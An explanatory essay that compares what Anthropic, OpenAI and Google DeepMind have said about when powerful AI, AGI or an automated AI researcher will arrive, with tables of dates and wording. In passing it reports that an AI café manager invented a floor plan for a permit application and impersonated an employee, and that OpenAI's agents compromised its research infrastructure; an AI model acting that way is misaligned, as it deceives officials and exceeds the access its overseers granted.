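AI systems have met the mathematical part of Amodei's definition, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes an early case. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. It was an ordinary language model working without mathematical software, and it tried the possible approaches one by one until it succeeded with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Few mathematicians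 had tried to refute the conjecture, because most thought it was true. AI systems have gone well beyond that result in the months since.

Performance in other sciences is harder to grade. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October share prospectus, which lists a molecular machine among Claude's biological discoveries. The prospectus describes the machine only as a possible gene-editing tool, and a discovery whose use is still uncertain is weak evidence of Nobel-level ability in biology.

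In Anthropic's own research, Claude's weak point is judgment about what to do next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made code for training a small model run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. A Nobel laureate's advantage presumably lies in making good choices like those researchers did.

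Long autonomous tasks are partly within reach. Anthropic reports that METR's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, has been doubling every four months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by about March 2026. At that rate the horizon would pass a 40-hour working week in October 2026 and two working weeks in February 2027, which fits Anthropic's statement that week-long tasks could come into range in 2027. But a 50% success rate is a low standard for a system meant to resemble a highly capable employee. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks as long as its time horizon, a model always completes a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. METR's tasks are also mostly well-specified software work. On AA-Briefcase, which tests models on a month of messy office work, the best model fulfilled every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

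Running a business is on neither list, but it is a useful test because it requires using ordinary software, dealing with people and keeping a plan going for months. Vending-Bench 2 is a simulation that gives a model $500 and a vending machine. Within a year, the leading models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player would pass $60,000. Some recent models did worse because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, so the scores don't measure ability alone.

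Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has also put models in charge of real premises. The AI manager of a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee to seek an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone don't show that an AI manager is worse than the average human. Amodei's definition requires more than average ability, though, and these managers were clearly not better than the most capable humans. Wiblin recorded the results on 3 July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

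AI could control laboratory equipment before Amodei included this ability in his list. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and carried them out on robotic instruments. That is enough if the property means only that a model can send working commands to a machine, but operating the instruments is only part of it if the property means running a research programme at the bench as well as a leading experimentalist.

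Single cases offer some evidence that AI can meet Amodei's speed requirement. In one that Anthropic describes, Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a task that would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, Claude worked at 8 to 12 times human speed, around the bottom of Amodei's range. Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show that Claude is typically this fast.

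### Every property, or most of them

The arrival date of powerful AI depends on how many of these properties a system needs. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI systems "will have the following properties", which most naturally means all of them, so the definition is met only when the last property is achieved. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI masters research-level mathematics in 2026, week-long tasks in 2027, laboratory work in 2028 and running a business in 2030. Powerful AI would then arrive in 2028 if the definition required any three of the four, but in 2030 if it required all of them.

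The same gap appears in probabilities. If each of four properties independently has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, the chance that all four arrive is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, while the chance that at least three arrive is about 82%. With six properties, as in Amodei's list, the chance of having them all falls to about 26%. The true gap is smaller because real abilities tend to improve together, driven by the same larger models and better training. It disappears only if all the properties arrive at once, which the uneven results of 2026 make unlikely.

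Someone using this list can therefore argue that powerful AI is nearly here if having most of the properties is enough, but anyone who requires all of them can cite the café in Stockholm as a counterexample. The word "most" in the first property is also open to interpretation, because Anthropic names four disciplines as examples and gives no full list to count against.

### What Anthropic said in 2026

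Amodei gave the date twice more in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out. For the rest of the essay he assumed "a decent chance" that it would come within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. His main reason was that AI's abilities had grown smoothly as developers added computing power and training. He added that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code and so was speeding up work on its successors. These dates are only for when the capability arrives. In a footnote, he explained that many effects on society might take a few years longer, which is why he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, even though he thought AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away.

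In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI with more computing power) held "for only a year or two longer".

| When | Wording | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei | "Could", as early as | From 2026 |
| March 2025, submission | "Could", as soon as | From late 2026 or 2027 |
| March 2025, web page | "We expect" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
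| January 2026, Amodei | A decent chance in one to two years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| June 2026, Amodei | Likely, if scaling continues a year or two longer | June 2027 to June 2028 |

The earliest date in the table slips from 2026 to the middle of 2027, but the claim also becomes stronger, from powerful AI being possible to its being likely under a stated condition. Someone who thought in 2024 that powerful AI was possible in 2026 and probable by 2028 could have written every line except the web page's without changing their mind. The web page is hard to reconcile with the June essay, because if powerful AI needed another year or two from June 2026, it would not arrive by early 2027. The later policy page still uses the word "expect", but its date is "the next few years", which is much less likely to prove wrong.

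None of these statements describes powerful AI as already here. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor, a related but different milestone. The prospectus still described that milestone as a goal in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets reaching it as the core of the business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Early December 2026 falls in the first months of the forecast window, so the absence of powerful AI does not yet count against either wording from March 2025, though the web page's version has only a few months left.

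Anthropic may also be slow to notice that powerful AI has arrived. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that the company might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after the fact. A late or disputed announcement is more likely still because most of the properties in Anthropic's definition have no agreed test.

### Powerful AI among the common milestones

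The common milestone closest to powerful AI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). AI that meets Anthropic's March 2025 definition could arrive somewhat earlier than TED-AI, because the definition requires top-level ability in most disciplines rather than in nearly all cognitive work, and sets no skill level for ordinary computer work. AI that meets Amodei's full definition will probably arrive at about the same time as TED-AI or a little later, because it must be more skilled than the best humans at everything a remote worker does, as well as having speed, millions of copies and control of equipment.

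Powerful AI almost certainly comes after the Automated Coder, because the Automated Coder has to excel at only one kind of work. It probably comes before superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it, because neither list requires a single system to be far above the best human. Powerful AI and superintelligence are easy to confuse, however, when millions of fast copies work together. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* describes powerful AI as what others might call AGI or even artificial superintelligence.

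It is less certain whether powerful AI would come before or after the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Nobel-level ability in computer science should include much of what a SAR needs, which suggests that the SAR comes first or at about the same time. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation on its own. He gave the same range for powerful AI, so the essay does not establish which comes first. TED-AI is therefore a reasonable match for powerful AI, but the match could be off by a full milestone in either direction.

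| Record | Submission to the White House | Anthropic's web page | Amodei's June essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Powerful AI, four properties; roughly TED-AI | The same | Powerful AI, which he had defined by six properties; TED-AI or slightly beyond |
| Date | Late 2026 or 2027 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Strength of the claim | Possible from then; "will be built" by January 2029 | Expected, with no probability | Likely |
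| Condition | Current research trajectories | None stated | The scaling laws hold for another year or two |
| Said when, and by whom | 6 March 2025, by the company | March 2025, by the company | 10 June 2026, by its chief executive |

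## OpenAI: superintelligence this decade and an automated researcher by March 2028

Anthropic gives years in its statements, while OpenAI uses looser phrases for superintelligence, such as "this decade" and "a few thousand days", which could mean any of several years. OpenAI gives exact months for an automated researcher, but presents them as goals.

### The Superalignment announcement

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), team leaders Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". Like Anthropic's "could", this means that arrival by a certain date is possible, but it gives no probability. Leike and Sutskever also aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, by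 July 2027.

That target was a deadline for a safety method, not a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. Leike and Sutskever explained in a footnote that they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so they chose the harder problem of aligning superintelligence, which they considered far more capable than AGI. Because a safety method has to be ready before the system that needs it, someone who gives superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 still has good reason to want the method by then. The target is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's median estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

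The target did imply a deadline for a different milestone, a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team planned to build this first and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work, so it had to exist before July 2027. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher, which it says could also do alignment research, by March 2028. If the two systems are about equally capable, the schedule has slipped by at least eight months since 2023, which is easy to miss because the goals have different names.

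OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. In September 2026, ten months before the target date, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

### "This decade" and "the coming decade"

In everyday use, "this decade" means the 2020s, which end on 31 December 2029. For anyone who counts decades from the year 1, it ends on 31 December 2030. OpenAI's 2023 sentence therefore covered either six and a half or seven and a half years.

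Two accounts from the same day changed the claim slightly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms research team to tackle dangers of AI ‘superintelligence’* (2023) reported that superintelligence could arrive "by the end of the decade", which keeps the deadline but emphasizes the decade's last year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, made a stronger claim in a post reproduced by the newsletter AI Authority, writing that there was "a good chance" of superintelligence this decade.

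"In the coming decade" usually means within ten years of the day someone says it, while "this decade" has a fixed end. Someone who said "in the coming decade" in 2023 and again in 2028 would be giving a final date five years later the second time, 2038 instead of 2033.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) contains the second phrase, "in the coming decade", in a paragraph of context that describes the stated goal of many leading AI companies. Counted from 22 October 2025, that decade ends in October 2035. The statement's signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The sentence containing that call, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted in its October 2025 invitation to sign, gives no date.

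So the date is the companies' goal. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060, or who doubts that the companies will ever succeed, could sign the statement without contradiction. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* correctly linked the phrase to what companies are trying to build, but introduced it with "according to the statement", so a hurried reader could take it for a forecast by more than 1,000 experts and public figures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does use the same phrase in a forecast, its own estimate that there is "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans.

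OpenAI has also given timeframes that run from the date of the statement. *Openai Ceo Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is A Few Thousand Days Away* quotes another of its statements from 2023, that AI might conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains "within the next ten years", or by 2033. This is consistent with its statement that superintelligence could arrive this decade, even though the lower milestone has the later date. If superintelligence could arrive by 2030, expert-level AI could certainly arrive by 2033.

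The same reasoning applies to a remark in October 2025 by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought superintelligence was possibly "less than a decade away" (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). The latest date that fits is October 2035, about five years after the latest date that fits "this decade". Pachocki may have become less optimistic than his colleagues were in 2023, but the remark doesn't show it, because 2029 is also less than a decade from 2025.

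### A few thousand days

In *The Intelligence Age*, a blog post of 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) expressed the wait for superintelligence in days, which can be converted directly into calendar dates.

| Days after 23 September 2024 | End date | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 | 5.5 |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 | 8.2 |
| 4,000 | 6 September 2035 | 11.0 |

The estimate is less precise than counting in days makes it sound. "A few" thousand could mean two, three or four, and each extra thousand days adds more than two and a half years, so the possible end dates span five and a half years.

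"A few thousand days" also fits poorly with "this decade". The end of 2029 was 1,925 days away when Altman wrote, so even 2,000 days would end about eleven weeks after the 2020s. If the decade ends in 2030, 2,000 days would fit but 3,000 would not. The two statements are too inexact to show whether Altman's expectations had slipped since 2023, because the answer depends on what "a few" means and which year ends the decade.

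Altman's sentence contains three claims of different strength. He says that superintelligence in a few thousand days is "possible", that it "may take longer", and that he is "confident we'll get there", but he attaches no date to the confident claim. The headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, keeps the "could", while the headline of the article that quoted OpenAI's ten-year statement drops it.

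### Goals with a month attached

OpenAI was much more specific in a livestream on 28 October 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Altman announced internal goals of building an automated AI research intern, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Some coverage presented the goals as forecasts, though a company can set a goal without expecting to meet it. Bellan wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" the goals, which implies that it was on schedule. The Information called them a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI "expects".

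A company chooses its goals for their effects, so a goal date need not match its managers' median, which is a belief about when something will happen. In an invented example, the managers privately give an automated researcher a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028, 50% by the middle of 2029 and 80% by the end of 2031. They might set the goal at March 2028 to make their teams hurry, or at the end of 2031 if missing a public deadline would embarrass them. Either goal would be honest, even though their median is the middle of 2029.

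The clearest evidence that OpenAI's March 2028 goal is also its median estimate would be a published 50% probability that the automated researcher will arrive by then. Neither its June 2026 plan nor its September 2026 progress report contains one.

A record of past goals would also help. If a company's goals were medians, it should meet about half of them on time. OpenAI says it met the intern goal, which is one success by its own measurements. If a company meets 20% of its ambitious goals, 50% of its median goals and 90% of its cautious ones, a single success is two and a half times as likely for a median goal as for an ambitious one, and more likely still for a cautious one. The result therefore makes it less likely that OpenAI sets hopelessly ambitious goals, but it can't show much more. The researcher goal is also harder, so success with the intern goal may not carry over.

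March 2028 looks more like a goal than a forecast, because a forecast that responds to new evidence seldom stays on the same month for so long. OpenAI still gave that date in June and September 2026, although Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved more than a year closer by April. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have expected fast progress all along, in which case reaching the intern goal on schedule would have given it no reason to change a forecast.

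### How far the intern is from a researcher

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes an automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, and Bellan reports that Pachocki described one that could deliver larger projects autonomously. To become an automated researcher, the intern would therefore have to at least finish longer work without help and decide what work is worth doing.

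On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published new figures on the first of these. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. So if the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task that agents could finish at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

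The agents may not have been improving. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers might have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks rise from 10% of the total to 65%, the average success rate rises from 24% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Part of the actual increase could come from researchers learning what to delegate. Better delegation is useful to OpenAI, but it doesn't bring an automated researcher closer, because such a researcher can't rely on someone else to pick out the tasks it is good at.

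Even if all of the increase came from better agents, a large gap would remain. If task length doubles every seven months, the length of tasks that agents complete 35% of the time would grow from 4–8 hours to roughly 21–43 hours, or about three to five working days, in the 17 months from October 2026 to March 2028. If it doubles every four months, as METR's time horizon has recently done, it would reach two to four working weeks. A larger research project can take months, and 35% would be a poor success rate for a researcher. OpenAI would probably need progress to accelerate further, or agents that can divide a long project into short tasks and recover from their own failures.

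Success also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code. Writing inference code can be a well-defined task, so this weakness falls within the intern's own job. An automated researcher that needed an engineer to finish three out of four such tasks would hardly be autonomous, even if its ideas were good.

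There is less evidence about who chooses research questions, but it mostly suggests that people do. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August. People set priorities and judged which results to pursue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These are impressions, but they suggest that the agents' contribution to ideas is growing from a low level.

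A survey in the same report gives a rough indication of how far OpenAI is from AI research parity. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. At parity, a team should be willing to give up all of its people to keep the AI. The comparison is loose because the question was hypothetical and losing the last few people would hurt a team far more than losing the first few. Still, 40% is hard to reconcile with parity in the autumn of 2026.

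### The plan of June 2026

OpenAI's newest plan gives no date for superintelligence. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which the press has called "Built to benefit everyone", lists an automated AI researcher as the first of three main goals. It describes an "internal belief" that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have" AI systems doing a significant fraction of its research together with its own researchers.

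This is the closest OpenAI comes to a forecast for that month, and it is weaker than the goal. "May" gives no probability, and AI could do a significant fraction of the research long before anyone would call it a true automated researcher. Altman and Pachocki might be cautious, or they might think the full goal will probably take longer. Someone who quotes March 2028 should specify which event they mean, because the description of the event changed but the month didn't. TechRadar also dropped the "may", reporting that AI "will" conduct the research.

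"A significant fraction" also depends on the measure. By August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, so by running time they already did about three quarters of the work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, the share of research and development work in which Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt. The Rundown AI gives Anthropic's figure for August as 26%. Depending on the measure, OpenAI's belief about 2028 could already have come true in 2026.

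In the plan, Altman and Pachocki also expect research done by AI to become the main factor setting the speed of progress "within the next few years". That resembles research parity, since the pace would depend more on the AI than on the people. If "a few" means two to five, the period ends between June 2028 and June 2031, which is after March 2028 in either case. OpenAI therefore expresses more confidence in a milestone near parity by around 2030 than in a substantial AI contribution by March 2028.

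All of these dates depend on OpenAI continuing at full speed, but in September it wrote that it would slow or stop development if it could not make a system sufficiently safe. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause did not change the March 2028 goal. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model again in August, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so restricting one model may delay the overall schedule very little.

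OpenAI's automated researcher is closest to the AI research parity milestone, though it could arrive before parity. OpenAI wants it to work under human supervision and does not require it to beat a team of the world's best researchers, so it could fall well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). OpenAI's statements about superintelligence refer to a much higher milestone.

| Record | OpenAI, 2023 | Altman, 2024 | Pachocki, 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* |
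|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Superintelligence, far above AGI | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Date | By the end of 2029 or 2030 | Between March 2030 and September 2035 | Before late October 2035 | By October 2035 |
| Strength of the claim | Possible | Possible, and "may take longer" | Possible | A goal of AI companies; the signatories make no forecast |
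| Condition | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Said when, and by whom | 5 July 2023, by the company | 23 September 2024, by its chief executive | 28 October 2025, by its chief scientist | October 2025, in the context paragraph |

| Record | Research intern | Automated AI researcher | June plan, share of research | June plan, pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI that does well-defined research tasks under direction | AI that sets research questions and delivers larger projects; near research parity | AI does a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside people | AI research by AI determines the pace of progress; near research parity |
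| Date | September 2026 | March 2028 | By March 2028 | Between mid-2028 and mid-2031 |
| Strength of the claim | Goal, which OpenAI says it met | Goal, with no probability | Believed possible | Believed, with no probability |
| Condition | None stated | Acceptable safety, as OpenAI added in September 2026 | None stated | None stated |
| Said when, and by whom | 28 October 2025, by Altman | 28 October 2025, by Altman; repeated by the company in September 2026 | 8 June 2026, by Altman and Pachocki | 8 June 2026, by Altman and Pachocki |

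## Google DeepMind: AGI by 2030, and what else the word AGI is used for

OpenAI's target dates are for an automated researcher, a milestone it defined itself, while Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has a date for AGI, a term with many competing definitions. Google DeepMind's own definition has five levels, so even inside the company "AGI by 2030" could refer to very different systems.

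### The wording on 2030

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind plans to stop AI from doing serious harm to humanity. In the plan's background assumptions, they say they are highly uncertain when powerful AI systems will arrive, but "find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030".

That sentence doesn't mention AGI. A longer passage on the same assumption names the milestone as Exceptional AGI, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper uses "short timelines" for the case where such a system arrives before the decade ends. Combining the two passages into "AGI by 2030" is fair, but the shorthand leaves out both the level of AGI and the word "plausible".

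Like Anthropic's "could", "plausible" is a much weaker claim than a median, since it means only that the chance is too large to ignore. In a 2022 forecast that Shah and colleagues review, Cotra gave transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, and her median was 2040. She could have called 2030 plausible, and so could a forecaster with a median of 2028.

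Shah and colleagues use this weak claim to justify an "anytime" approach, which favours safety measures that the company could quickly add to its current training methods over foundational research that might take many years. As with OpenAI's Superalignment deadline, even a small chance of AGI by 2030 is reason enough to have the measures ready. They are also wary of forecasts in general, and cite a review of 95 predictions about AI in which the experts' predictions contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They note that in 1960 the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years.

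Google DeepMind's evidence for short timelines is weaker than it looks, because the forecasts it cites are for other milestones. Its main example comes from the prediction site Metaculus, where forecasters in October 2024 gave AI an 80% chance of passing a demanding Turing test by 2029. Three judges would each interview the AI and three people for two hours apiece, and the AI would pass if at least two judges took it for a human. Passing for human is much easier than outperforming 99 out of 100 skilled adults at their own work. The median forecasts it quotes for transformative AI, and for machines that outdo human workers at every task, range from 2040 to 2061, although all of these forecasts predate the progress of 2026.

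### Five levels of AGI

Exceptional AGI is the fourth of five levels in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper rates AI systems on how well they do a task compared with people (performance) and how wide a range of tasks they can do (generality). A general system has to reach the following standard on most cognitive tasks.

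| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso AGI", and some older articles use that name.

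The arrival date depends heavily on which level counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues classed the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI, so by their scheme one form of AGI existed before Google DeepMind published its date. They think Competent AGI fits most earlier definitions best. Shah and colleagues chose the much higher Level 4 because many of the most extreme risks are likely to appear at that level.

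Among the common milestones, Exceptional AGI is closest to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) but somewhat easier to reach. It has to match the 99th percentile, which would be the programmer ranked 10,000th if a million people wrote software for a living, whereas TED-AI has to match the very best. It also has to do this on only "a wide range" of tasks, while TED-AI has to do it on "virtually all" of them. Level 5 is closer to TED-AI than its name suggests, because it requires a system to beat every human but sets no minimum margin, whereas the AI Futures Project's superintelligence has to win by a wide margin.

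No agreed test can show that a system has reached any of these levels. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and did not specify what share of tasks a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, gives the levels only partial credit for this reason. It also finds no fixed procedure for revising them, so the laboratory that wrote them can change them at its discretion. Google researchers were still working on measurement in May 2026, when *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposed a list of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

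### Hassabis's definition and dates

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, uses a different standard. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, he describes AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and expects it in "probably only a few short years". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) calls the essay a personal manifesto, so the forecast is better read as his own than as the company's.

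Hassabis's definition requires every capability of the brain but doesn't specify a level of skill. A system in the top 1% on most tasks could qualify as Exceptional AGI but fail his definition because it can't, for example, find its way around an unfamiliar building, which brains do easily. Another system might have all the brain's capabilities at an ordinary level, which would satisfy his definition but reach only Competent AGI. Either of the company's milestones could therefore come first. One missing ability is enough to delay the milestone Hassabis defines, and *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that in August 2025 he named memory as a key gap.

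His predicted dates for AGI became much earlier in late 2024 and have changed little since. That autumn he spoke of AGI arriving in as little as ten years. By January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away, or between January 2028 and January 2030. If "a few" means two to five years, the 2026 essay implies a date between July 2028 and July 2031, and "short" suggests the earlier part of that range. The two ranges overlap too much to show a change of mind. Both times he said "probably", which is a stronger claim than the company's "plausible".

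The policy Hassabis proposes in the essay doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. He wants an American standards body to test leading models for up to 30 days before release. Its rules would apply to models that pass thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which the body would keep updating, so nobody would have to decide whether a model was AGI. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. That would delay AGI, a possibility he doesn't address in his forecast.

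### Work, test scores and profits

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this definition to Exceptional AGI, but the match depends on what counts as work. In a hypothetical economy, 60% of wages pay for cognitive work and 40% for physical work, and an AI system outperforms people at 80% of the cognitive work and none of the physical work. The system is AGI under OpenAI's definition if only cognitive work counts, but not if all work counts, because it then outperforms people at only 48% of the total.

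Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value. A definition based on economic value may also require companies to deploy the system, which laws or customs could prevent long after it became capable of the work.

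*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without reference to the economy. It tests for this with adapted versions of psychologists' tests for people. Following a standard theory of human intelligence, it divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only those two models, so the latest official score was for a model already a year old.

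The score depends so heavily on breadth that major progress in one area can leave it unchanged. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the theorems AI proved in 2026 could not raise the total. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. A model that still scores zero there can't exceed 90%, however good it is at everything else.

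Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as human-level AI, "not economy-level AI". A perfect score would not require the specialist knowledge of a surgeon or a tax lawyer, so their AGI needs much less depth than Exceptional AGI. Morris and colleagues had already warned that this approach is risky because tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a computer.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a median date of the end of 2028 for a company to have publicly released a model scoring above 95%, and an 80% chance of this by the end of 2030. The forecast requires progress on memory, which Khoja and Hiscott think will take one breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. If no such model is out by the end of 2030, an event he considered 80% likely will not have happened.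 Google DeepMind called AGI by 2030 only plausible, so its statement could still have been correct if AGI had not arrived by then.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also contained a clause about AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and made Microsoft its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

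A profit threshold is easier to check than most definitions of intelligence, but it doesn't measure how general a system is. A narrow product with enough customers could make $100 billion, and a fully general system might never do so if equally good rivals forced its price down. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. That expiry date doesn't show that either company expected AGI by 2030.

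The contractual test no longer appears to be in force. On 27 April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. Microsoft presented the new agreement as more predictable.

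### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people said AGI had arrived well before Google DeepMind published its date. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading chatbots already qualified because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that generality isn't enough if the answers aren't reliably correct. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI, and said a day later that he didn't mind if others didn't call it that. o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find relatively easy.

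Dean Ball made his claim about Claude Opus 4.5 after many others had changed their minds. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they would need another decade. Wiblin says Karpathy reversed himself two months later, as tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave Claude to work on substantial projects alone. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning in those two months. The model had only become less likely to fail at any one step of a long task. On the scored definition, that improvement would not add any of the missing 10%.

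In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra objected that Claude Opus 4.5 still could not do some useful cognitive work, such as managing a vending machine profitably. She thought agents were worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and that this explained why they struggled with long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at one-off tasks. She also finds the term "AGI" vague and tries to avoid it.

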